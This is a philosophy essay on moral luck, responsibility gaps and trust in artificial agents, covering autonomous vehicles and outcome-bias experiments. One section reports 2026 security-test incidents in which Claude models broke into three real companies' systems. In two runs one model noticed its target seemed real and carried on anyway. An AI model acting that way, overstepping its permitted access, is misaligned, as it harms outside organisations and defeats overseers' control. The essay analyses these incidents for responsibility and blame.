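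Semler concluded in January 2025 that existing AI systems lacked mental states and had only minimal moral competence, although artificial moral agents were possible in principle. AI systems have become much more capable since then, and philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a mental state, so this conclusion may not last.

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller would add that to be responsible for an action, an agent must be aware of it as its own. If no artificial agent can have this awareness, none can deserve blame, so luck cannot affect how much blame they deserve. This would be a better reason for Buechner's claim than the one he gives, but it would not apply to the people who make and use these agents.

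Buechner hesitates to say that an agent is free of responsibility whenever it cannot understand that it was the one who acted. He imagines a man who plans a murder while awake and carries it out in his sleep without knowing it. It is not obvious that we should excuse him. If we blame him, it is presumably because he was awake when he made the plan. When an artificial agent understands nothing about itself, only the people who built or instructed it had that kind of awareness.

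### Hidden facts and one's own place in the situation

An artificial agent may be unable to assess a danger because it lacks a fact that will decide the outcome, such as whether a child is about to run out from behind a parked van. People often lack such facts too. Better sensors would reveal some of them, and a driving system might notice the child sooner than a human driver. But no driver, human or artificial, can know everything that will affect a journey, so the outcome will still depend partly on luck.

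Buechner alleges a different limit, which resembles Perry's failure to realise that he was the shopper with the torn bag. A delivery van, for example, might receive the message "van 12 has worn brakes" but continue at its usual speed because its software does not identify van 12 as the van it is controlling.

A driver who cannot know where a child will run may still be driving as carefully as anyone could, but Van 12 is driving dangerously whether or not it meets a child. Its makers could find this out by sending the same message to some test vans and checking whether they slow down. If they sold the vans without testing them, they would be careless, and whether anybody died would be a matter of luck. So Buechner's limit, if it is real, gives the makers one more risk to guard against and does not protect them from moral luck.

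### Two firms and one death

Suppose that two delivery firms, Alder and Birch, operate vans with the same software in similar towns. They take the same care over everything, except that both skip a recommended test. The test would have shown that the vans often fail to see cyclists when the sun is low. Without it, a fleet causes one fatal crash in every 2 million trips on average, and each firm makes 1 million trips a year. The expected number of fatal crashes is therefore 0.5 per firm. If crashes happen independently, the chance that a firm gets through the year without one is

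e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61.

Although the firms are equally careless, the chance that only one of them has a fatal crash is 2 × 0.61 × 0.39 ≈ 0.48.

Now suppose that one of Alder's vans kills a cyclist and Birch has no fatal crashes. The managers who skipped the test at Alder and at Birch are in the same position as the two drivers with neglected brakes. Software comes between the managers' decision and the death, just as the brakes came between the driver's neglect and the child's death in Nagel's example. Having a machine in the chain of causes does not obviously change who is to blame. It might if the software were itself a responsible agent, because we often think another person's free choice reduces our own responsibility for what follows.

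If both firms had run the test and taken every other reasonable precaution, nobody at either firm would be to blame. Alder's managers would then be like Williams's lorry driver.

The size of a fleet also affects how much we can learn from its record. Suppose that a firm that runs the test has only one fatal crash in 10 million trips, so that its chance of having one in a year is 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095. An outsider thinks it equally likely that a particular firm ran the test or skipped it. If the firm then has a fatal crash, the chance that it skipped the test rises to

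0.393 / (0.393 + 0.095) ≈ 0.81.

A year without a fatal crash lowers the chance of carelessness in a fleet to about 40%. That is some evidence of care, whereas a single driver's safe trip is almost none.

Over 100 million trips, each firm could expect about 50 fatal crashes, but one might have 43 and the other 57. Someone who thinks luck in outcomes affects blameworthiness seems committed to saying the managers of the firm with 57 crashes are more to blame. This is harder to believe than the same claim about the two drivers, perhaps because both groups of managers could have foreseen roughly how many crashes their decision would cause.

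### Taking risks for the user or for the designer

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Johanna Thoma (2022) asks on whose behalf an artificial agent makes its decisions if it cannot be responsible for them itself. The agent might be a proxy for an individual user, or for the sort of person who used to make such decisions one at a time. Or it might be a proxy for a designer or regulator, who settles many of these decisions at once. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem, and argues that the answer makes a practical difference when decisions involve risk.

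In one of Thoma's examples, an artificial rescue centre can send its only team to either of two accidents. At one, the team will certainly save one person. At the other, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The expected number of lives saved is higher at the second accident (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). But Thoma thinks many people would choose to save one person for certain, and that this choice is neither irrational nor immoral.

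A designer, by contrast, may have to set one rule for 100 such choices, all independent of one another. The cautious rule saves exactly 100 people, while the risky rule saves 150 on average and has a less than 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. In this case, insisting on the cautious rule seems unreasonable.

Thoma's other example is a self-driving car approaching a person who is stumbling at the side of the road. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance of a crash that would kill the two people in another car.

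| | Stay in lane | Change lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fatal collision | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Deaths if it happens | 1 | 2 |
| Expected deaths in one case | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Expected deaths in 100,000 cases | 300 | 200 |

Many drivers would stay in lane to rule out killing two people, but a designer who cares about total deaths will want the cars to change lanes. Designers usually try to make an artificial agent maximise the expected value of the goals they give it. Thoma points out that by doing this they tacitly adopt the designer's perspective, although few discuss the choice.

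Luck also plays a much larger part in the user's outcome than in the designer's. A user whose car changes lanes will almost certainly hit nobody, and is extremely unlucky if the car kills two people. The designer can predict that the policy will lead to close to 200 deaths, and Thoma puts the chance of more than 250 at about 0.7%. Someone who wants to keep luck out of moral judgement therefore has a reason to focus on the designer's policy rather than the user's collision.

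Thoma reports a similar argument by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin. They think it is unfair to hold some users responsible because their cars happened to cause harm, when others used the same type of car in the same way. Their solution is to hold all users of that type of car responsible together. Thoma adds that holding the company responsible would also avoid the problem of moral luck.

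Sharing responsibility among all the users works well for compensation, because no single user has to pay the whole cost of bad luck. It works less well for blame. If the unlucky user did nothing wrong, neither did the others, so blaming all of them only increases the number of people blamed unfairly. Assigning responsibility to companies reduces the role of luck when each company makes a huge number of trips, but does not remove it. Alder and Birch are both companies, and they followed the same policy with different results.

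Both answers to the moral proxy problem have drawbacks. More people will probably die overall if cars decide on behalf of their users, while users will have to live with the consequences of choices they would have rejected if cars decide on behalf of designers. Thoma also thinks this problem challenges the popular view that users and designers share responsibility. It seems unfair to hold a designer responsible for extra deaths that result from respecting users' caution, or to hold a user responsible for a gamble that makes sense only across thousands of cases.

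### Responsibility gaps

In some cases it is hard to find anyone to hold responsible. Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap in 2004. He argued that the makers and operators of machines that learn can't fully predict or control what the machines will do, so by the usual standards of control and knowledge, these people are not responsible for the results. In 2007, Robert Sparrow gave the example of an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers could not have predicted the attack, the commanding officer did not order it, and punishing the weapon would make no sense. Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to use such weapons.

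Semler takes a more precise definition from Christian List. A responsibility gap exists when an agent that cannot be responsible does something, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and an ordinary person who had done the same thing would have been responsible. Semler adds that the agent must at least be capable of acting wrongly. If a bank manager puts a giraffe in charge of security and it walks off with the money, only the manager has acted wrongly, so there is no wrongful theft that still needs a culprit. But if somebody puts a child in charge of welfare payments and the child distributes them unfairly, the child has acted wrongly without being accountable. Whoever appointed the child is to blame for the appointment, but perhaps nobody is to blame for the unfair distribution.

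If today's artificial agents have no mental states, they are like the giraffe, and what they do leaves no gap in Semler's sense. The families of Sparrow's soldiers may not be satisfied to hear that the weapon was incapable of wrongdoing, because they want to know who is to blame for the deaths.

Responsibility gaps and moral luck both arise from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control. This idea rules out blame that people want to give in the case of the two drivers, and leaves them with nobody to blame in the case of Sparrow's weapon. Someone who accepts moral luck can therefore close some of the gaps. The managers at Alder could not have predicted the cyclist's death, but because they skipped the test, on this view they are to blame for the death as well as for their carelessness. But if the makers of a system took every reasonable precaution, they are not blameworthy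 even on this view, and neither is the faultless lorry driver.

Another response to the gap is to ask for something other than blame. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) discusses a researcher who lets an AI agent handle her correspondence. It deals with dozens of messages an hour, so she can't check each one. She gives it rules and priorities in advance, reviews its work afterwards, and revises the instructions. One day it sends a colleague's unpublished manuscript to the wrong person.

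Baum and colleagues think that the researcher owes the colleague an answer even if her instructions were reasonable. They call this strict moral answerability because it doesn't depend on fault. She is open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what she did. They argue that she is answerable even for a mistake nobody could have foreseen, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against mistakes of that kind. The company that supplied the agent may also be fully answerable, since one party's duty to explain does not reduce the other's.

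This account of what people who use such agents owe to others is sensible and consistent with the control principle, which limits blame but not requests for an explanation. However, it closes the gap only for those who wanted an explanation, because there is still nobody to blame if the researcher has a good excuse.

Luck also remains, as Baum and colleagues acknowledge. It depends less on whether the agent acts well in a particular case than on whether the researcher's instructions happened to anticipate the cases that came up. Another researcher might take on the same duties and give her agent the same instructions, but have no leak to explain because she never receives a confidential manuscript. Baum and colleagues say that distinguishing justification, excuse and blame can deal with this. It can if people judge the instructions by what the researcher could have known when she wrote them,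 as those who deny moral luck recommend.

### Regret without fault

Some people would not be satisfied with an explanation either, and would also expect the person behind the system to feel something about the harm. *Driving with the Machine* (Story, 2022) describes a ride in a Tesla whose owner, Charlie, calls the self-driving software "Ego". Charlie watches Ego constantly, takes the wheel when it does something odd, and thinks of the driving as teamwork. Story compares this to people acting together, where one person can be to blame for something another did. If a user's negligence allows Ego to cause a crash, the user is to blame, and moral luck affects him because he did not fully control what Ego did.

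A careful user may be as blameless as a spectator, but Story thinks there would be something unsavoury about a user who told himself so and left it at that. The user should feel a special regret about choosing to take the car out that day, and this regret might lead him to apologise or make amends. It is close to Williams's agent-regret. Charlie said that if the car hit someone while he was paying attention, he would "probably" still feel mostly responsible.

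In 2022, the philosopher Trystan Goetze applied agent-regret to the people who develop autonomous systems. On this view, developers are morally entangled with what their systems do, and should take responsibility for any harm the systems cause, even when the developers are not to blame. This is compatible with the control principle, because people take responsibility after the event and need not have been at fault to do so.

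The comparison with the lorry driver is weaker for developers than for users. The lorry driver was at the wheel, whereas a developer may have been one of hundreds who each wrote a small part of the software years earlier, and may learn of the death from the news. It is unclear how many of them should feel agent-regret, or how strongly.

But a developer, unlike the lorry driver, can often correct the fault in every other vehicle. Many developers would pass Williams's test by still feeling that they ought to act after an insurer had paid the victim, but that may only show professional duty. A better test is to suppose that another company has also repaired the software already. If the developer still wants to write to the cyclist's family, professional duty can't easily explain it.

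### The evaluation breaches of 2026

A real case from July 2026 involves most of these issues. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company's Claude AI models had "gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three different organizations" during tests of their cybersecurity skills. OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident nine days earlier, which led Anthropic to review its own tests. The review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026).

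The tests asked the models to find hidden information in a fictional computer network. Kumari, in *Anthropic says its AI models breached three companies during security tests*, reports that the instructions told them that they had no internet access and that everything around them was simulated. This was false. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) says a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment with it, left the systems connected to the public internet.

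In the most serious incident, the fictional company happened to share a real company's name. The model, Claude Opus 4.7, could not reach the simulated company and broke into the real company's systems instead. Anthropic presented this as a security failure, but it also illustrates luck in outcomes. If whoever invented the fictional company had picked an unused name, the same misunderstanding might have done no harm in those runs. Someone who denies moral luck should judge the people responsible for the error by how careful they were, including whether they checked the connection and the name, and not by whether a real company was harmed. Someone who accepts moral luck can also blame them for the breach if they were careless.

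Luck also affected who found out. According to Reuters, two of the three organisations did not know about the breaches until Anthropic contacted them. Another developer might have made the same mistake and never looked for it. It would have escaped criticism, but nobody would say it deserved less. The control principle is about how much blame people deserve, so it does not rule out luck in how much they receive.

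The models' mistake was mostly about the world. Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations* quotes Anthropic's finding that in most cases they held "a false belief about whether the environment was real". A human tester with the same instructions could have made the same mistake. In a sense the models were also wrong about their own place in the situation, because they thought they were in a simulation. But this was not the limit that Buechner alleges, because their instructions had misled them, and an agent that understood "I" perfectly well could have believed those instructions too.

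Anthropic's response resembles what Goetze recommends. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* quotes the company as approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", although its testing partner was also involved. With the words "as if", a company can take on the repairs without saying how much of the blame it deserves. A company also has commercial and legal reasons to say this, so the statement is weak evidence that anyone felt agent-regret.

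False belief explains only part of what the models did. Kumari reports that in two of the four runs of the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 noted that its target seemed to be real, reasoned that the target must still be part of the exercise, and carried on. According to Financial Express, the internal research model stopped when it recognised that it had reached a real system. If these models could deserve blame, this difference would matter even to someone who denies moral luck, because it is a difference in how they responded to the evidence they had. Each model's way of responding came largely from training it did not choose, so if the models were blameworthy at all, they would be subject to constitutive luck, as people are.

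## What trust requires beyond reliance

People give tasks to artificial agents every day, but philosophers disagree about whether such agents could deserve blame for failing. Like most philosophers who write about trust, Buechner thinks that trusting someone involves more than relying on them to perform a task. So when he argues that it is sometimes irrational to trust artificial agents, he means more than that they may do the task badly.

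### Betrayal and disappointment

Merely relying on something means counting on it to behave in a certain way, without thinking it owes this to anyone. People we trust can betray us, whereas something we merely rely on can only disappoint us. In 1986 the philosopher Annette Baier illustrated the difference with Kant's neighbours, who supposedly used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not let them down, because he had never taken on the job of telling them the time. Someone who had promised to wake them and forgot would have let them down.

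Philosophers disagree about what trust adds to reliance. Baier thought that we trust people when we rely on their goodwill towards us. Richard Holton objected in 1994 that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill but does not trust her. Holton, drawing on Strawson, thought that we trust someone when we rely on her and are ready to resent her if she lets us down and to feel grateful if she does not. He described a drama-class game in which a player closes his eyes and falls, relying on the others to catch him. The player can decide to trust them without first being convinced that they will catch him, but he will feel betrayed if they step aside.

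According to Katherine Hawley, we trust someone to do something when we believe that she has a commitment to do it and we rely on her to keep it. *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions* (Donati, 2024) quotes her example of a precious glass vase. If a friend promises to look after the vase and carelessly breaks it, the owner can demand an apology. If a shelf collapses under it, the owner may be upset, but it would be silly to feel betrayed by the shelf. In another of Hawley's examples, a woman always brings too much lunch to work because she is bad at judging quantities. A colleague who counts on the leftovers will go hungry if she finishes her lunch one day, but he cannot complain that she broke his trust.

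An artificial agent can print "I will book the tickets by Friday", which would create a commitment if a person said it. On Hawley's account, the booking is a matter of trust only if someone is really committed to making it, and the committed party may be the company that runs the agent.

### Jack's perfect record

Buechner defends the distinction between trust and reliance with the case of Jack, who has done a task every time Jill asked him. If this record is all she knows about him, Buechner thinks she should not trust him to do it again. Jack may have done it because he felt like it, not to please Jill or meet an obligation, so he could easily change his mind. Buechner says the same about artificial agents, and criticises early work on digital trust for treating a high enough success rate as sufficient for trust.

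As advice about what to predict, this is too pessimistic. Suppose that the task is feeding Jill's cat and that Jack has done it all 50 times she has asked. A standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely. It puts the chance that Jack will feed the cat next time at

(50 + 1) / (50 + 2) ≈ 0.98.

If Jack has been acting on a whim, his whims are remarkably steady, and Jill has an excellent reason to rely on him.

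The case is more useful for showing what Jill can demand of Jack. If he refuses the next time, she may be surprised, but she has no grounds for complaint unless he had agreed to feed the cat. Jack may also have been free on all 50 evenings, in which case his record doesn't show what he would do when feeding the cat was a nuisance. Someone who has accepted responsibility for a task has a reason to do it even then. An artificial agent's record can have the same gap if the agent has faced only easy cases, though the obvious remedy there is harder tests.

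Buechner thinks responsibility is not enough either, since Jack might know that he is responsible for the cat and still often fail to meet his responsibilities. So Jill also needs a normative expectation of him. This usually means an expectation that someone ought to do something, not just a prediction that they will. Buechner instead explains it as an expectation that Jill *should* have. But anyone who has read the tide tables should expect high tide at noon, even though the sea has no obligation to produce one. Buechner needs the usual meaning, because his own explanation would also fit well-founded reliance on a machine.

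### The Buechner–Tavani model

Buechner and Herman Tavani built normative expectations into a model of trust that they meant to cover both people and artificial agents. According to the model, Jill trusts Jack to feed the cat when five conditions hold:

1. Jill has a normative expectation that Jack will feed the cat.
2. Jack is responsible for feeding it.
3. Jill is disposed to expect that he will do so responsibly.
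4. Jill's expectation could turn out to be mistaken.
5. Once the first four conditions hold, Jill develops a disposition to trust Jack.

The fourth condition allows for risk. In Buechner's view, a definition that removed all risk would either fail to describe what people mean by trust or be impossible to follow. The fifth condition uses the word "trust" to define trust, which looks circular. *A Revision of the Buechner–Tavani Model of Digital Trust* (Buechner 2020) explains that a disposition spares people from having to re-establish that the other conditions hold. We can therefore take the fifth condition to mean that Jill's attitude lasts, so she does not have to reassess Jack every evening.

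Buechner doubts that the second condition requires Jack to be morally responsible for the task, because he would then wrong Jill whenever he failed to do it, even if the failure harmed nobody. People can let each other down in small ways without doing anything morally wrong. But if the responsibility is so slight, it is less obvious why a machine could not have it, as when someone says that a thermostat is responsible for turning on the heating. Buechner answers that Jack must also know that he is responsible. He thinks an artificial agent cannot know this about itself, because it has no self and so no first-person standpoint.

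### Trusting oneself

In 2020 Buechner revised the model by adding that people must trust themselves before they can trust anyone else. The new conditions repeat the original five, with the same person as both truster and trustee. For example, Jill must have a normative expectation that *she* will do such-and-such, and she must be responsible for doing it.

One of his reasons is that people change. Anyone who makes a plan has to trust a later self to carry it out, and Buechner argues that if Jill could not trust her future self to do what she now thinks right, she could not trust Jack to do what she expects of him. The 2020 paper mentions Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, to show that people can have normative expectations of their future selves. But Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he did not trust his future self, and he trusted the crew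 to keep him there.

Buechner adapts a better reason from the philosopher Keith Lehrer. Suppose a student applies a rule of logic correctly but doesn't know why it is valid, and someone offers to explain. Before she can reasonably accept the explanation, she has to judge whether this person deserves her trust. If she doesn't trust her own reasoning, she has no reason to accept that judgement either. In 2025 Buechner added that trusting oneself is a first-person activity, through which people learn what it is for *them* to trust.

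A reviewer of the 2025 paper objected that a person who is unfit to drive might not trust himself to drive but might trust somebody else to. Buechner replies that this person still trusts himself to recognise when he is unfit to drive, and that trusting others requires this sort of self-trust. His reply is plausible, since someone with no confidence in any of his own judgements would have no reason to prefer a sober friend to a drunk stranger.

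However, the reply supports a different condition from the one in the model. If we put the truster in both roles, the first condition requires him to expect that *he* will do the driving, not that he will judge well who should drive. He does not expect to drive, yet he plainly trusts his friend. Buechner could repair the model by requiring only some basic confidence in one's own judgement. Small children may not meet even that requirement, since they trust their parents long before they have any opinion of their own judgement, although Buechner could deny that this is full trust.

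### Ticket machines and the people behind them

Buechner sees a dilemma for anyone who talks about trusting artificial agents. If trust is only reliance, people can trust artificial agents, but only as they can trust a car not to break down. If trust involves normative expectations, it seems to require agents that understand what others expect of them, and nobody knows whether artificial agents can have the mental states needed for this. Buechner compares artificial agents to a person with dementia who no longer understands such expectations. If we ask this person to do something important and they don't do it, we should not blame them, because we should have known not to entrust them with it.

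Buechner and Tavani take their solution from the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker, who described how people trust strangers. Passengers on an underground platform rely on each other to behave normally, leaving enough room for everyone to stand safely, and would resent being pushed. This is default trust, which people have unless they find a good reason to drop it. Trust becomes *diffuse* when it extends to a whole organisation. A traveller can resent an airline for its dismal service without resenting any particular employee. She can also trust mechanics she will never meet, because she trusts the personnel office to hire competent ones and the managing director to supervise the personnel office.

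Walker treated an airline's ticket machine as a surrogate for the people who work there, and Buechner does the same with artificial agents. A surrogate stands in for the responsible people of an institution, so trusting it amounts to trusting them. Suppose a bank uses an artificial agent to pay its customers' bills. A customer thinks the bank ought to pay her rent on time, and does not merely predict that it will. The managers are responsible for the payment even if the agent understands nothing about responsibility. She expects them to take this responsibility seriously, although she could be wrong. If her landlord is not paid, she will want an apology from the bank.

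A surrogate does not need every property of the people it stands in for. A human ticket clerk has to be conscious to do the job, but a machine only has to issue the right ticket when a passenger enters the right details. Buechner says a surrogate must have the properties essential to the work, but he leaves open which properties these are in each kind of institution. An agent that pays bills needs very few of a bank manager's properties, but one that decides whether a customer has a good excuse for a late payment may need many more.

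An agent loses its surrogate status when it does not work properly. Buechner's examples are a broken ticket machine and an artificial agent that reasons badly. He also worries about language models that state falsehoods without warning, such as those in New York City that advised small-business owners to break the law. A model that represents a bank, for instance, might even undermine trust by inferring from philosophy papers that deny free will that nobody is responsible for anything.

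A surrogate cannot lose its status the moment it malfunctions, because then no surrogate could ever fail anyone. A traveller who pays for a ticket and gets nothing will blame the airline, even if the machine broke only a second earlier. Buechner gives a better rule elsewhere in the paper, when he writes that we do not treat a ticket machine as a surrogate if we *know* that it is broken. This fits the idea of a default, which holds until there is a reason to abandon it. But people often do not know when an artificial agent has gone wrong. A traveller can see a ticket machine's blank screen, but a false answer from a chatbot may look exactly like a true one.

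To be a surrogate, an agent must also have someone to represent. A person who downloads a program from an anonymous source and tests it may have good reason to rely on it, but there is no institution behind it for her to trust.

### Two answers in one paper

Buechner gives conflicting answers on whether surrogates can satisfy the revised model. In section 4.2 of the 2025 paper, he writes that on this model there are "no circumstances in which it is rational to trust digital agents", because they cannot trust themselves and being a surrogate for people who do does not help. In the conclusion, he writes that on the same model it is rational in some situations to trust artificial agents if they have surrogate status.

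His argument supports the more permissive answer, because the self-trust conditions he lists apply only to the truster. When a customer trusts her bank's artificial agent, she is the truster, and nothing prevents her from trusting herself. Her trust does not require the agent to trust itself, although the agent would need self-trust in order to trust her.

Section 4.2 assumes that both parties need self-trust. Buechner had given a reason in *A Revision of the Buechner–Tavani Model of Digital Trust*, where he described trust as reciprocal, with normative expectations on both sides. Trust is reciprocal in this way among passengers who share a platform, but none of the five original conditions requires reciprocity, and a traveller can trust an aircraft mechanic who has never heard of her.

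Even if both parties needed self-trust, surrogates could still qualify. If trusting the bank's agent amounts to trusting the managers, the managers are the other party, and they can trust themselves. Buechner says it makes no sense for an artificial agent to be a surrogate for self-trust. Yet he allows people to attribute normative expectations to a surrogate by stipulation, although he thinks having such expectations requires consciousness and a first-person standpoint. He needs to explain why people can't attribute self-trust to one in the same way.

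The stricter answer would be right about an artificial agent with no institution behind it. If Buechner is correct that such an agent has no self, it cannot be responsible for a task in its own right, and both versions of the model rule out trusting it. In 2020, however, he called it an open question whether a program could have a self, and conjectured that artificial agents might take part in trust relations without one, as long as they could reason competently with the concept of a self. Tavani, in *Levels of trust in the context of machine ethics*, used the original model to argue that people and artificial agents can have trust relationships, though he distinguished several levels of trust.

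### Reliable AI and trustworthy AI

Governments and companies often describe their aim as "trustworthy AI", and the European Union built its AI Act around the phrase. Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that they should say "reliable AI" instead or drop the phrase. Donati reports that Ryan distinguishes three accounts of trust. The rational account requires only that an agent perform well. An artificial agent can do that, but this is really an account of reliability. The affective account requires the agent to have some feeling towards the person who trusts it, and the normative account requires it to be responsible for what it does. Ryan thinks AI meets neither requirement.

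Other critics reach the same conclusion in different ways. Joanna Bryson treats trust as a relationship between peers, and denies that people and software are peers. Fabio Fossa argues that a person can betray us because she chooses between goals, whereas an artificial agent can only malfunction because designers decide its purpose. This argument was stronger when designers wrote out each goal. In Anthropic's security tests, for example, one model stopped when it saw signs that its target was real, and another carried on. That looks something like a choice, but to betray someone, an agent must also have owed them something.

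Ryan and Buechner disagree less than their wording suggests. If a bank's payment agent lost a customer's rent payment, both would hold the people at the bank responsible. Buechner would add that the customer trusted the agent as their surrogate, while Ryan would say the customer only relied on it. Ryan's wording has a practical advantage, because people who talk about trusting a machine may forget to ask who is accountable for it.

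Donati thinks we leave something out when we say only that we rely on artificial agents. If a thermostat fails, the house gets cold, but a driverless car may swerve towards one pedestrian instead of another. She suggests that trust comes in degrees, and that sophisticated artificial agents belong somewhere between people and inanimate objects. She leaves the details of this weaker kind of trust for later work.

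High stakes alone do not show that someone trusts a thing rather than merely relying on it. A skydiver's life depends on a parachute, but the skydiver only relies on it. Donati considers a similar case, the landmine, and replies that an autonomous weapon differs because it assesses the situation and decides whether to attack. Her argument therefore depends on how artificial agents make decisions. But if a car's developers decided in advance how it should weigh one life against another, its passengers could be trusting the developers, rather than the car, to have decided well.

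Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp argued in 2023 that an artificial agent has obligations that come from its function, and is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to fulfil them. These obligations vary with the function. A system that scores credit applications may need to explain its decisions so that people can understand why they were refused a mortgage. A diagnostic system may not need to if its patients could not follow the explanation. Donati objects that this definition is too broad and leaves out the moral side of trust. The definition would also seem to count a good tin opener as trustworthy.

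Donati prefers the view of Giacomo Zanotti and his colleagues, who treat trust in people and trust in AI as separate notions with a common core. They say both start from reliability, have an ethical dimension, and matter most when people are vulnerable. This is a sensible account of what to look for in an artificial agent. A hospital should care whether a diagnostic system treats patients fairly, not only how often it is right. But the hospital can test for fairness, as it can for accuracy, and then rely on the system to be fair.

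To see whether people need even a weak notion of trust in the agent itself, suppose everyone who built a driverless car did their job properly, but the car still makes a poor decision and a passenger breaks her arm. She has no good reason to resent the people who made it. If it would make sense for her to resent the *car*, even slightly, then she trusted it and did not merely rely on it. Donati does not explain what the car would have owed her, so it is simpler to say that she trusted the makers, who did not let her down, and relied on the car, which did not work as she expected.

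## How people and language models judge cases that differ only in luck

Philosophers on both sides of the moral luck debate tend to assume that people blame a careless driver more if she hits someone. Psychologists have tested this assumption many times, and the results depend on whether they ask about wrongness, blame or punishment, and on whether participants judge one driver or compare two.

### Outcomes, intentions and beliefs

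In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave students descriptions of risky decisions, such as a doctor's decision to operate. The students knew everything relevant that the decision-maker had known, and also the outcome. They rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the result was good, an effect Baron and Hershey called outcome bias. They were also more willing to let the decision-maker decide on their behalf when the result was good, so luck affected something close to trust. Students who were asked said outcomes should not count, but outcomes still influenced their ratings.

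A medical decision can be poor without being morally wrong, but Fiery Cushman's 2008 experiments dealt with moral judgement directly. According to the summary in *Mental states* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2026), people judged an action wrong mainly to the extent that the agent wanted to cause harm and believed that harm would follow, whether or not it did. Their judgements of blame and punishment depended much more on the outcome. So the same person might say that two drunk drivers acted equally wrongly, but that the one who killed a pedestrian deserves more blame.

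According to Kneer and Machery's *No luck for moral luck* (2019), Liane Young, Shaun Nichols and Rebecca Saxe argued in 2010 that people blame an unlucky agent mainly for having a false belief, however bad the outcome. Suppose a father leaves his small son beside a bath, reasonably believing that the boy will stay there. If the boy climbs in and drowns, the father has caused a death, but he has also been wrong about what his son would do. *How considering false histories changes our moral judgments*, published in Nautilus, describes a version in which the father is wrong but nobody gets hurt. People still judged him more harshly than when he was right.

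Luck still plays a part under this explanation, because the father has no more control over whether his reasonable belief is true than over whether the boy drowns.

### Judging one case or comparing two

Kneer and Machery used a similar story. Anna leaves her two-year-old son standing next to a bath while she answers the phone, and comes back five minutes later to find him drowned. Beth does exactly the same and finds her son where she left him. Kneer and Machery had 196 people in the United States each read about one of the mothers, and another 95 read about both. Participants rated on scales from 1 to 7 how wrong and how permissible it was to leave the boy, how blameworthy the mother was, and how much punishment she deserved.

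The researchers measured the effect of the outcome with Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. In a later experiment with the same story, for example, the average punishment was 4.60 for Anna and 3.15 for Beth, and the spread was about 1.90, so

*d* = (4.60 − 3.15) / 1.90 ≈ 0.76.

Psychologists conventionally call a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The two groups gave these results:

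| | *d* when people read one story | *d* when they read both | Share of those reading both who rated the mothers the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blameworthiness | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

People who read only Anna's story rated her more blameworthy than people who read only Beth's story rated Beth. But most people who read both stories rated the mothers equally blameworthy. A small minority blamed Anna more, and far more people than that wanted to punish her more. Kneer and Machery found much the same with a toymaker who buys paint from a supplier with a history of lead problems and does not test it. Of 320 people who read both a version in which three children die and a version in which the paint is safe, 83% rated the toymakers equally blameworthy, but only 55% gave them the same punishment.

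The two designs test different things. Someone who reads only about Anna has to judge how risky it was to leave the boy when they already know that he drowned. Someone who reads both stories can see that the mothers took the same risk. If people who read both still blamed Anna more, that would be good evidence that they think luck itself matters. If the extra blame mostly disappears, it looks like a bias, because people give it up once they see that only luck separates the two cases.

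In a further experiment on the source of the bias, Kneer and Machery asked 566 people, who each read one story, how likely an accident had been. The average answer was 58.8% for Anna and 47.4% for Beth. People also agreed more strongly that Anna, rather than Beth, should have realised an accident was likely, although they saw no real difference in what the two mothers actually knew or believed. The analysis suggested that the drowning made an accident seem more probable, which made Anna seem more negligent and therefore her act more wrong. The evidential reply to moral luck predicts this pattern.

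Raising the estimate after a drowning may be reasonable, because a reader who has no idea how dangerous it is to leave a toddler by a bath can learn something from one accident. By Laplace's rule of succession, one drowning raises the estimated chance from 50% to (1 + 1) / (1 + 2) ≈ 67%, and one safe return lowers it to about 33%. The actual gap of 11 points is much smaller than the 33 points this rule gives. However, whether Anna was negligent depends on what she could have known when she left the room, and she could not have known the outcome.

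Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń's *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias* (2023) reports ten experiments with 2,043 people. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) describes one of them, in which people estimated the risk before they learned the outcome and then judged the case again. The first estimates were about the same in both groups. After learning of a bad outcome, people thought that harm had been more probable and that the agent was more negligent, more to blame and more deserving of punishment. These effects ranged from about 0.46 to 0.83.

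People who learned of a bad outcome also thought the agent had had less reason to expect things to go well. This result is the most informative because an accident can justify a higher estimate of the risk but cannot change the reasons someone had before it happened. It is strong evidence of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has occurred.

But the extra blame did not always go away when people compared cases. In Kneer and Skoczeń's side-by-side experiment, the outcome had only a small effect on estimates of probability and negligence, but a larger one on blame and punishment. The wording of the questions may explain part of this. Cushman pointed out to Kneer and Machery that his questions used "blame", while theirs used "blameworthy". Unpublished results suggest that outcomes affect answers about "blame" more. Perhaps people take "blame" to be about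 how to treat someone and "blameworthy" to be about what she deserves. Enoch and Marmor use a similar distinction to explain why people treat the unlucky driver more harshly.

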